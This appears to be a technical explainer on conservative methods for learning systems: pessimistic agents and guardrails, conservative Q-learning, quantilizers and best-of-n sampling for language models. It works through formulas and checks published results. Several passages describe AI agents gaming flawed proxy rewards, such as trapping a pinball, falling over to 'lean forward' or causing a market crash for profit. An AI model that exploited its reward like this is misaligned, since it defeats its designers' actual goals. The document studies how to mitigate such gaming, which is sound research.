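An agent can also be pessimistic about what its actions will cause. The ensemble then consists of hypotheses about how the world works, each weighted by its plausibility given past observations. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that collects the most plausible hypotheses until their total weight exceeds a chosen fraction. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. They call an agent with a fraction of 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

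*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate check that rejects dangerous actions. Its parameter, α, works in the opposite direction, so a smaller value makes the guardrail more cautious. A hypothesis is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more plausible ones, so lowering α includes more hypotheses. The guardrail takes the highest probability of harm that any included hypothesis predicts and rejects the action if this exceeds a threshold.

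The next table shows how each setting would select from four invented hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Counts if the fraction is at least | Counts if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | any value | any value |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| C | 8% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| D | 2% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The weighted average chance of harm is 5.4 per cent. The worst case is 2 per cent at α = 0.1, 30 per cent at α = 0.05 and 90 per cent at α = 0.01. Small changes in α can therefore change the decision. A worst case over too few hypotheses can also be less cautious than the average.

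Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, they consider a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Past data can't count against this second hypothesis, as with the variant hypotheses in the 2024 argument by Cohen and colleagues against KL penalties. While it is in the set, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to a mentor, who may be a human.

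If w is the twin's initial weight, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − fraction)/w.

For a "95% pessimistic" agent, this guarantees nothing unless the twin starts with more than 5 per cent of the weight. If that weight, w, is one in a million, 99 per cent safety requires a fraction of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise the weight of the true hypothesis and its twin. The result also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster may also avoid a new kind of success.

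Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks its mentor for help less and less often and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. In the long run the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever its degree of pessimism, so it doesn't simply copy the mentor. No one can compute this agent for a rich set of hypotheses, so no one knows how a practical version would behave.

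Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the initial weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ their bound never underestimates the true risk. They tested the guardrail in a simulated game where an agent tries to earn a high reward by repeatedly choosing among ten actions. If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and ends. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the rewards, so guaranteeing the bound with 95 per cent confidence requires an α below 0.00005.

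With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. In between, the results resembled those of a simpler guardrail based on the average predicted risk, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. At high α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The researchers also list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

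## Conservative Q-learning

The pessimistic agents described above could act, see what happened and revise their hypotheses. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns only from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's log of treatments and their results. This suits problems where a half-trained policy could do damage, but the agent can't try an action to find out whether it has overrated it.

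### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Many offline methods estimate a Q-value for each action in each situation. This is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training moves each Q-value towards a target:

target = reward received + γ × Q-value of the next action,

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. In Q-learning, the next action is whichever one has the highest Q-value. The records show results only for actions that someone took. For all the others a neural network has to extrapolate, and taking the maximum picks out the actions that it overrates most.

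Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5 points. That error enters the target for the previous situation, whose estimate then enters the target for the one before it. If every step adds the same error and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to about 152 points. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a vicious cycle in which the policy moves towards overrated actions and so further from the data.

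Taking the minimum over an ensemble doesn't reliably prevent overestimation. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. The lowest of 20 Q-value estimates still exceeded the policy's true value by about 2,500 to 885,000 points, in a task where good policies score a few thousand. With two estimates, the excess reached 26 trillion. A reward model normally stays fixed while a policy trains against it, but Q-values serve as their own training targets, so their errors can grow without limit.

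### The loss

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the usual training loss. In its most common form, the loss is

½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × average of [log(sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions) − average Q(s, a) for actions in the data],

where s is a situation and a is an action. The first term is the ordinary prediction error, computed only on recorded actions. The log-sum-exp inside the brackets is the optimistic version of the softmin at T = 1, plus a constant. It lies close to the highest Q-value when one action stands out, so reducing it pushes down whichever actions look best. The last part pushes up the Q-values of recorded actions, which keeps the penalty from dragging down everything. The CQL coefficient α sets the strength of both pushes.

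Differentiating the loss shows how they balance. Let an action's share be exp(Q) for that action divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, and let its frequency be how often it appears in the data for that situation. If every action has its own separate Q-value, the loss is lowest when

Q(a) = target(a) − α × (share(a)/frequency(a) − 1).

Actions whose share exceeds their frequency lose value, and the others gain. The coefficient α is in units of reward, so the same α may not have the same effect if a developer multiplies all rewards by ten.

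The correction depends on the share of records in which an action appears, not on the number. An action that appears in 10 of 100 records gets the same correction as one that appears in 100,000 of a million, although the estimate for the second is far more reliable. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the correction by the number of records, so it shrinks as records are added.

### Two actions by hand

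Suppose a situation ends after one action. Action A makes up 90 per cent of the records and had an average reward of 1. Action B makes up the other 10 per cent and had an average reward of 1.5, perhaps through luck. There are no later rewards, so these averages are the targets.

The preference switches where the two Q-values are equal, which gives each action a share of ½. B's Q-value is then 1.5 − α × (0.5/0.1 − 1), or 1.5 − 4α, and A's is 1 − α × (0.5/0.9 − 1), or about 1 + 0.44α. These are equal at α = 0.1125. Solving the same equations for other values of α gives this table.

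| α | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1125 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.23 | −0.57 | 14% |
| Very large | 1.27 | −0.93 | 10% |

As α grows, B's share approaches its frequency of 10 per cent. The Q-values then reflect how often people chose each action and hardly depend on its reward, so a policy that follows the shares imitates the data. Any α above 0.1125 prevents a mistake if B is really worth 0.5 but gives up half a point each time if B is really worth 1.5, and the records look the same in both cases.

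The formula has no finite answer for an action with a frequency of zero. Nothing in the loss stops the action's Q-value from falling, so it would fall without limit if each Q-value were stored separately in a table. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the Q-values of many actions, which limits the fall. How far CQL lowers the Q-value of an untried action therefore depends on the network as well as on α.

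### The lower bound and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the estimated value of a policy a lower bound on its true value. The theorem covers a fixed policy π and a version of the penalty that pushes down the actions π would choose. With high probability, the bound holds in every recorded situation if

α > C × R/(1 − γ) × the largest value of 1/(D√n) over all situations.

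Here R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of records for a situation, and C depends on how noisy the environment is and how much confidence the developer wants. D is the chi-squared divergence of π from the policy that produced the data. Some methods use this divergence in place of a KL penalty. Another theorem in the paper shows that the policy with the highest CQL value maximises the return estimated from the data minus α/(1 − γ) times the average of D.

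With R and C equal to 1, γ at 0.99 and D at 0.5, the required α is 2 if the situation with the fewest records has 10,000, 20 if it has 100, and 200 if it has one. The last case is the realistic one for robotics, because a robot's sensors almost never give the same readings twice. When Kumar and colleagues tested a fixed α on simulated robots, they set it to 5.

The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so individual Q-values can still be too high. In the example, A's Q-value exceeds its true value of 1 for any positive α. Without the part that raises the Q-values of recorded actions, the penalty would give a much looser bound, but one that holds for every action. On the hopping robot, that version underestimated the policy's value by 23 to 157 points, compared with 7 to 43 for the usual version.

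The theorem assumes that every action appears in the data for every situation, which excludes the untried actions that motivated the method. It also treats each Q-value as a separate entry in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to linear models and to an idealised kind of neural network, but not to the deep networks used in practice.

The policy must also differ from the data. If the two match, D is zero, so the penalty vanishes while the sampling error remains, and no α is large enough. Suppose the policy in the example follows the shares and B's true value is 0.5. At α = 1, the policy's estimated value is 0.89 and its true value is 0.88. At α = 5, the estimate is 0.98 and the true value is 0.93. Raising α increased the overestimate because it moved the policy towards the data. The theorem assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover this effect.

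Even where the bound holds, it applies only to the recorded reward. If the reward signal overrates something common in the data, CQL will treat the inflated value as well supported.

CQL did well on mixed data. When half of the hopping robot's records came from a random policy and half from an expert one, CQL scored 110.5, where 100 is roughly expert level, and imitation scored 10.1. When the records came from moderately good and expert policies, imitation scored 111.9 and CQL 111.0. Imitation was clearly better on one robotic-hand task, scoring 56.9 to CQL's roughly 40.

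### Letting a target set α

To avoid choosing α directly, Kumar and colleagues let training adjust it. They choose a target τ for the gap in the brackets and replace α × gap with α × (gap − τ). Training adjusts the Q-values to reduce the loss and α to increase it. So α rises when the gap is above τ and falls towards zero when it is below, which means that a larger τ makes training less pessimistic.

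| Experiments | Setting |
|---|---|
| Simulated walking and hopping robots | τ = 10 |
| Kitchen robot and robotic hand | τ = 5 |
| Atari games, first 20% of another agent's records | α = 0.5 |
| Atari games, 10% of the records | α = 1 |
| Atari games, 1% of the records | α = 4 |

The Atari experiments use a larger α when there is less data, which is consistent with the theorem, but the paper doesn't derive the values from it.

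The automatic version helped most in mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. In three of them, it succeeded 53, 15 and 14 per cent of the time with τ = 10, compared with 21, 2 and 5 per cent with α fixed at 5. The gains were small on most of the walking and hopping tasks. The largest reported gain on these tasks, from 1,002.8 to 1,866.1, may involve a copying error. The higher figure is also the score for a different dataset, and another comparison in the paper gives 1,563.2 for the same method and data.

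The researchers tried values of 2, 5 and 10 for τ. At 2, α sometimes climbed into the millions and Q-values fell as low as minus a million. This may be because the gap can't go below the entropy of the recorded actions. With two equally common actions, that entropy is log 2, or 0.69, so a target of 0.5 would make α rise forever. At 10, Q-values on some human demonstrations diverged to above a million, while 5 kept them under control.

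Kumar and colleagues point out that they could make this choice by looking at Q-values for recorded actions, without running any policy. This works for detecting a runaway estimate but helps less in choosing between two stable settings, and both 5 and 10 were stable for the walking and hopping robots.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to design in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They train a network on past designs and their measured quality to predict how good a design is, then adjust a design step by step to raise the prediction. Without a penalty, this search finds designs whose quality the network overestimates. So during training, they run 50 steps of the search from recorded designs, lower the predictions for the resulting designs, and raise those for the recorded ones.

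Their rule also adjusts α to keep the gap between the two sets of predictions below τ. They first rescale the quality scores to a common range so that one τ can work for many problems. They set τ to 0.5 for continuous designs, such as robot bodies, and to 2 for discrete ones, such as DNA sequences. Rescaling removes the dependence on units, but someone still has to decide how large a gap to allow. In a test on two problems, the results showed little sensitivity to τ. Raising τ also made the search more stable, which is odd because a higher τ permits more overestimation.

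The method's normalised score averaged 0.985 across seven problems, compared with 0.852 for an ensemble mean, 0.829 for an ensemble minimum and 0.750 for a single unpenalised model. Each score was for the best of 128 proposed designs, so a method could do well even if most of its proposals were bad. The advantage came from the continuous problems. On one DNA task, the unpenalised model scored slightly higher, at 0.977 against 0.945.

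### Choosing α without running the policy

Choosing α by comparing policies trained with different values means running them in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues write in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that most papers on offline learning do this anyway and report results for the best settings. They give CQL as an example, because its developers built it on algorithms already tuned in the same environments and chose a learning rate by testing policies there. Kumar and colleagues' remark about not needing to run policies seems to apply only to τ.

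Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training settings can be chosen from recorded data alone. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies with different settings and ranked them by estimated value at the start of the task. One ranking used the Q-values from each policy's own training. The other used fitted Q evaluation, which freezes a policy and trains a new Q-function to predict its results. They then ran every policy to measure its actual value.

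The original Q-values were too high on every task. On the hardest tasks, which involved a simulated humanoid, the method that does not keep policies near the data appeared to produce the best policies but produced the worst. Fitted Q evaluation reduced the overestimates. Its ranking of policies had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks for the two methods that keep policies near the data, but the correlation remained low for the unrestrained method on humanoid tasks.

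Paine and colleagues conclude that offline selection is within reach, but they didn't test CQL, and their results suggest that α would be especially hard to choose this way. Policies trained with a low α are freer to take actions outside the data, so their values are the most likely to be overestimated. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would then favour too little pessimism. CQL's own Q-values are even less suitable for comparing policies, because a higher α lowers the estimate for a given policy by design.

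Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy from records is as hard as measuring a policy's value from them. Suppose someone had a reliable selection method. They could add a first step to the task, with the option to either take a known reward and stop, or continue with the policy. The method would show whether the policy is worth more than the known reward, and they could estimate the policy's value by repeating this with different rewards.

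The number of recorded episodes needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task. With four actions and 20 steps, the worst case is on the order of 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion episodes. Real tasks may be much easier, and if all the candidate policies are equally good, any choice will do. But a developer would need some reason to think their task is easy, such as records that cover everything the candidates might do.

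They also tested selection among CQL policies for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, trained with different values of α and amounts of training. They trained the policies on half of one million recorded steps and used the other half to choose among them. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently did better than choosing at random.

Their method picks the Q-function with the smallest Bellman error, which measures how far its values are from their own targets. An advantage is that ordinary validation can set the method's own parameters, but the method works well only if one of the candidates is nearly optimal. It also seems a doubtful way to choose α, since CQL's penalty is designed to move Q-values away from their targets. On two simple control tasks with better coverage, the researchers got good results by using fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and Bellman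 error to choose among them.

Jeong and colleagues tried to make the choice matter less by subtracting a multiple of the estimate's uncertainty, so the penalty shrinks where the evidence is good, though someone must still choose the multiple. Their method outperformed COMBO, an extension of CQL that uses a learned simulator, by 23.7 per cent on a standard benchmark, although Kumar and colleagues had argued that uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for offline learning.

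Chen and Chen (2025) warn in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that too much conservatism can prevent improvement. They use a milder restraint, adding a term for imitating the data to the target. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) proposes regularization whose strength varies with the situation. (It calls the CQL coefficient β, the usual symbol for the KL coefficient.) *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) still uses the original CQL penalty to train teams of agents, and leaves α as a setting to choose.

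### Use in language models

CQL is still mainly a method for control problems. Kumar and colleagues mention recommendation systems as an application of reinforcement learning, but all their experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of language models have less need for CQL because they can usually generate new responses and score them with a reward model. Their training data then isn't fixed, and their main concern is the reward model's accuracy.

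The clearest use in language models is implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They used the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 and treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. ILQL learns Q-values from recorded text, then uses them to adjust the probabilities of a second model trained to imitate the same text. This second model gives a small probability to almost every token, including some that never occur in a given context and whose Q-values may be badly wrong. The CQL penalty lowers those Q-values.

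For tokens, the penalty is the same as the cross-entropy loss in ordinary language-model training, with Q-values in place of the model's usual outputs, so it adds little computation. Snell and colleagues had to tune α carefully when they generated text from the Q-values alone, but almost any small value below 1 worked when they included the imitator. The imitator already limits the choice of tokens, and ILQL also uses the lower of two Q-value estimates as its target, so α is only one of three sources of pessimism.

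One study compared several methods on a dialogue task in which an agent asks questions about an image and loses points for questions that get a yes or no answer. The table shows each method's best score and how much its scores varied across settings.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| One step of policy improvement | −5.91 | 0.35 |
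| CQL on single tokens | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | −10.85 | – |

CQL alone barely beat imitation of the best dialogues and was more sensitive to its settings than any other method in the table. CHAI, an earlier adaptation of CQL that scores whole utterances, performed about as well as ILQL when well tuned, but it was less stable and took more than twice as long to generate text. When yes-or-no questions were not penalized, the recorded dialogues were already close to optimal, and ILQL did no better than imitation.

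Some later work on language agents avoids this kind of training. *QLASS* (2025) uses Q-values to guide an agent's search one step at a time, but trains the network that predicts them by supervised learning. The paper argues that an agent can produce an unlimited number of texts, random exploration rarely finds a useful one, and rewards are too sparse to keep Q-learning stable.

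## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

The methods described so far change what a system maximises, either by adding a penalty or by lowering some of its scores. A quantilizer keeps the scores unchanged but does not fully maximise them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea at a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose reward does not account for whether it causes a crash. The harder such an agent searches for profit, the more likely it is to find a strategy where that omission matters.

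### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and samples one from the top fraction q of the distribution. At q = 0.1, it ignores the lowest-ranked 90 per cent and picks at random from the rest. At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it always picks the highest-scoring action that D can produce, so a larger q is more pessimistic.

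Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of action a. Cutting D down to its top fraction divides the probability of each remaining action by q, except that an action on the boundary may get less, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let every action have a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and assume that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

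expected hidden cost under Q ≤ expected hidden cost under D ÷ q.

Suppose that a trusted person would do something disastrous in one decision out of a million, and that the proxy reward ranks this action first. A maximiser would take it every time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in 10,000 decisions, however high its score. A KL limit does not guarantee this, because the quantilizer's KL divergence from D is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could take the disastrous action 38 per cent of the time.

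*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting any.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a worst-case sense, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. Suppose the designer knows only that the average hidden cost under D is at most k, and an opponent decides which actions carry the cost. If a strategy makes some action 100 times as likely as D does, the opponent can put all the cost on that action, raising the strategy's expected cost to 100k. The strategy's worst case therefore depends only on the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability.

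A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies the probabilities D gives the top-ranked actions by 100 and drops the others, so no strategy that raises each action's probability by at most the same factor can earn more proxy reward. A strategy that takes an action D never takes has no guaranteed limit on harm, because the opponent can make that action arbitrarily harmful without changing the average harm under D.

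Carey points out that this affects many ways of combining imitation with optimisation. For example, an algorithm might choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has a probability of zero under D, so the algorithm's possible loss is unlimited.

The result assumes that the designer knows nothing about which actions have hidden costs. A trader who knows that only very large orders can crash a market would do better to rule out those orders than to choose at random among the profitable ones.

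### A rule for q

The bound can be turned into a rule for choosing the fraction:

smallest acceptable q = expected hidden cost under D ÷ largest expected cost the designer will tolerate.

If the disaster in the example costs $10 million, its expected cost under D is $10 per decision. A designer who will tolerate an expected cost of $1,000 per decision can set q to 0.01. If the designer will tolerate less than $10, even imitating D is too risky.

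Neither number is easy to obtain. The proxy reward leaves out the hidden cost, so someone has to estimate it separately, and most of it may come from very rare events. To be 95 per cent confident that disasters happen less than once in a million decisions, an auditor would have to examine about 3 million decisions and find no disasters. The tolerable cost is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on what the designer thinks the benefits are worth.

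A designer who can express the hidden cost in the same units as the proxy reward doesn't need the second number. They can instead choose the q with the highest guaranteed value, which is the average proxy reward of the top fraction q minus k/q. The table assumes that proxy rewards under D are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed value, k = 0.005 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.5 |
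|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 94.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 94.95 | −400 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 50.0 | −4,900 |

The best q here is √(2k/100), which is 0.01 for the smaller cost and 0.1 for the larger one. Most of the gain in proxy reward comes from the first tenfold cut in q, while the possible cost grows tenfold with each tenfold cut. Setting q too high is also safer than setting it too low. Using q = 0.1 when 0.01 would be best loses about 4 points, while using 0.01 when 0.1 would be best loses about 40.

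*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. It too takes the agent's threshold as given, and lists letting the agent adapt it as an open question.

### When the proxy leaves out benefits

So far the proxy reward has left out only harms. Carey extends the theory to cases where it may also leave out benefits.

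If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. The average hidden cost under D may be low only because some actions' benefits offset the harm from others, and a quantilizer may drop the beneficial actions. At q = 0.01, a possible benefit of one point lowers the guarantee by 99 points.

If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating D, never from an intermediate q. Which of the two is better depends on how large the worst harm is.

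When hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose D chooses equally often between an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and one with a hidden harm of 1,000. The proxy slightly prefers the harmful action. The hidden effects average zero under D, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks the harmful action and loses 1,000. The example works with any number in place of 1,000, so the loss has no upper limit.

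### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games. For each game, he ranked recordings of people playing by a deliberately flawed proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

| Game | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Recordings | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
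|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games. The maximiser was easy to beat, since Carey chose proxies that it would exploit, and plain imitation beat it too. Quantilization clearly outperformed imitation only in Hopper, at the smallest fraction Carey tried, although he writes in the abstract that it outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

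The theory predicted a different pattern, since it gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is a penalty for using the bumper trick and can't be positive. Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has only a sample of D and learns only an approximation of the top fraction. This could matter a lot, because the top 1 per cent is 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball, which is very little for training a deep network.

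Hopper may also have suited the method because leaning forward was correlated with better performance among the human players, so the top-ranked recordings were better examples to copy. In that case, the success at q = 0.01 came from a proxy that was informative about human play, and it is little evidence that the method protects against a misleading one.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

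A language model can serve as the trusted distribution. The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is then best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest score. Developers use this method widely because it doesn't require training the model further.

A response can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. So best-of-n, like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, makes no response more than n times as likely and raises the expected hidden cost at most n-fold. A smaller n makes the method more pessimistic. At the largest n that Coste and colleagues used, the bound allows a 12,500-fold increase.

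*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given response. If no two responses have the same score, this probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the given response and G is the chance that it scores lower.

They also correct a formula that many papers had used for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. The formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most give the better one every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model has so many possible responses that the n draws rarely include the same one twice.

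At n = 100 the limit is about 3.6 nats, one nat less than for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. It is lower because best-of-n returns a response from below the top 1 per cent in 37 per cent of cases, when none of the 100 draws comes from the top 1 per cent. On average its choice outscores 99.0 per cent of the model's responses, compared with 99.5 per cent for the quantilizer. But both methods make a very rare response at the top of the ranking about 100 times as likely, so they are equally risky in that case.

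### How large n should be

Overoptimization also occurs in best-of-n sampling when n is large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) includes a worst case in which the resulting loss grows with the square root of n. Suppose the reward model's typical error on the language model's responses is ε, and all of the error falls on a single response, which the language model gives with probability 3/n. That response can then be overrated by ε√(n/3), and it has a 95 per cent chance of appearing among the n draws.

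The paper proposes a chi-squared version of best-of-n that avoids this growth. But Sriraman and Block (2026), the second of whom worked on both papers, report in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that ordinary best-of-n mostly did better in practice when n was well tuned. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or a judge would prefer the chosen response to another one, and the reward model's error by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal, and the chi-squared version can be arbitrarily worse than their new variant.

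Their variant penalises the E_M-divergence, which is the total amount, summed over all responses, by which the policy's probability for a response exceeds M times the original probability. It is zero exactly when no response becomes more than M times as likely, which is the quantilizer's condition with q = 1/M. They prove that with suitable settings, which the developer still has to choose, the variant is optimal too, and that its performance does not fall as n grows.

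Win rate is a poor measure of the harms that quantilizers are meant to limit. A response that causes a disaster counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy response that loses. Disasters that happen once in 10,000 responses lower the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduce hedging, a way to calculate n, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They collect proxy and true-reward scores for a sample of responses and convert the proxy scores to percentiles. They use both sets of scores to calculate the average true reward at any n, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which that average stops rising.

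This n can be small. Suppose a response's true value equals its proxy percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 per cent are exploits worth nothing. The best n is then 9 or 10, with an average value of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for a single draw and 0.36 at n = 100, so a large n is worse than no selection. The best n is 4 if exploits make up the top 5 per cent, and 31 if they make up the top 0.1 per cent. Making exploits ten times rarer raises the best n only about threefold.

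HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as n rises or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose that responses between the 40th and 50th proxy percentiles, or between the 99th and 99.5th, have a true reward of 1 and all others have a true reward of 0. The average is 0.105 at n = 1, 0.04 at n = 6, 0.25 at n = 138 and close to zero at n = 1,000, so it changes direction at least twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases, which is the usual picture of reward hacking. In other cases, HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point.

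They also tested two softer methods. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). A smaller λ, the inverse temperature, is more pessimistic, and at λ = 0 the scores have no effect. Best-of-Poisson sets n to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are evenly spread, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so a developer could use it to preview the results of training at different values of β.

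In one experiment, the researchers altered the proxy so that it was wrong only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. For n of about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They then used the data and small reward models from Coste and colleagues' experiments, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A good choice of n or λ kept the true reward at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell, but λ = 0 worked best where the proxy was misleading from the start.

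The calibration needs true-reward scores, and Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this as a main limitation. They suggest using an expensive reward model or an AI judge once, to set the parameter for a cheaper reward model. This works for common failures such as flattery or padding. But a calibration set of 10,000 responses will almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-million harm, so it can't show which n would make that harm too likely.

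### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A limit on n restrains every response equally. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. The method trains a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response. The network predicts badly for text unlike its training examples, so its error is used to measure unfamiliarity. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward and picks the response with the highest result. Researchers in reinforcement learning had used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore new situations.

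Yu and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
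|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline at large n and also had the highest peak. On the other two sets, selecting the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The researchers think a reward model relies on superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than those it trained on. On BigBench-Hard, its choices at n = 512 were right less than 2 per cent of the time.

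The penalty may succeed partly because of formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long solution that reached a wrong answer and ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place, a drop they attribute mainly to the format. An unusual but correct solution would lose points in the same way.

They also varied the strength of the penalty, λ, on GSM8K.

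| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at n = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

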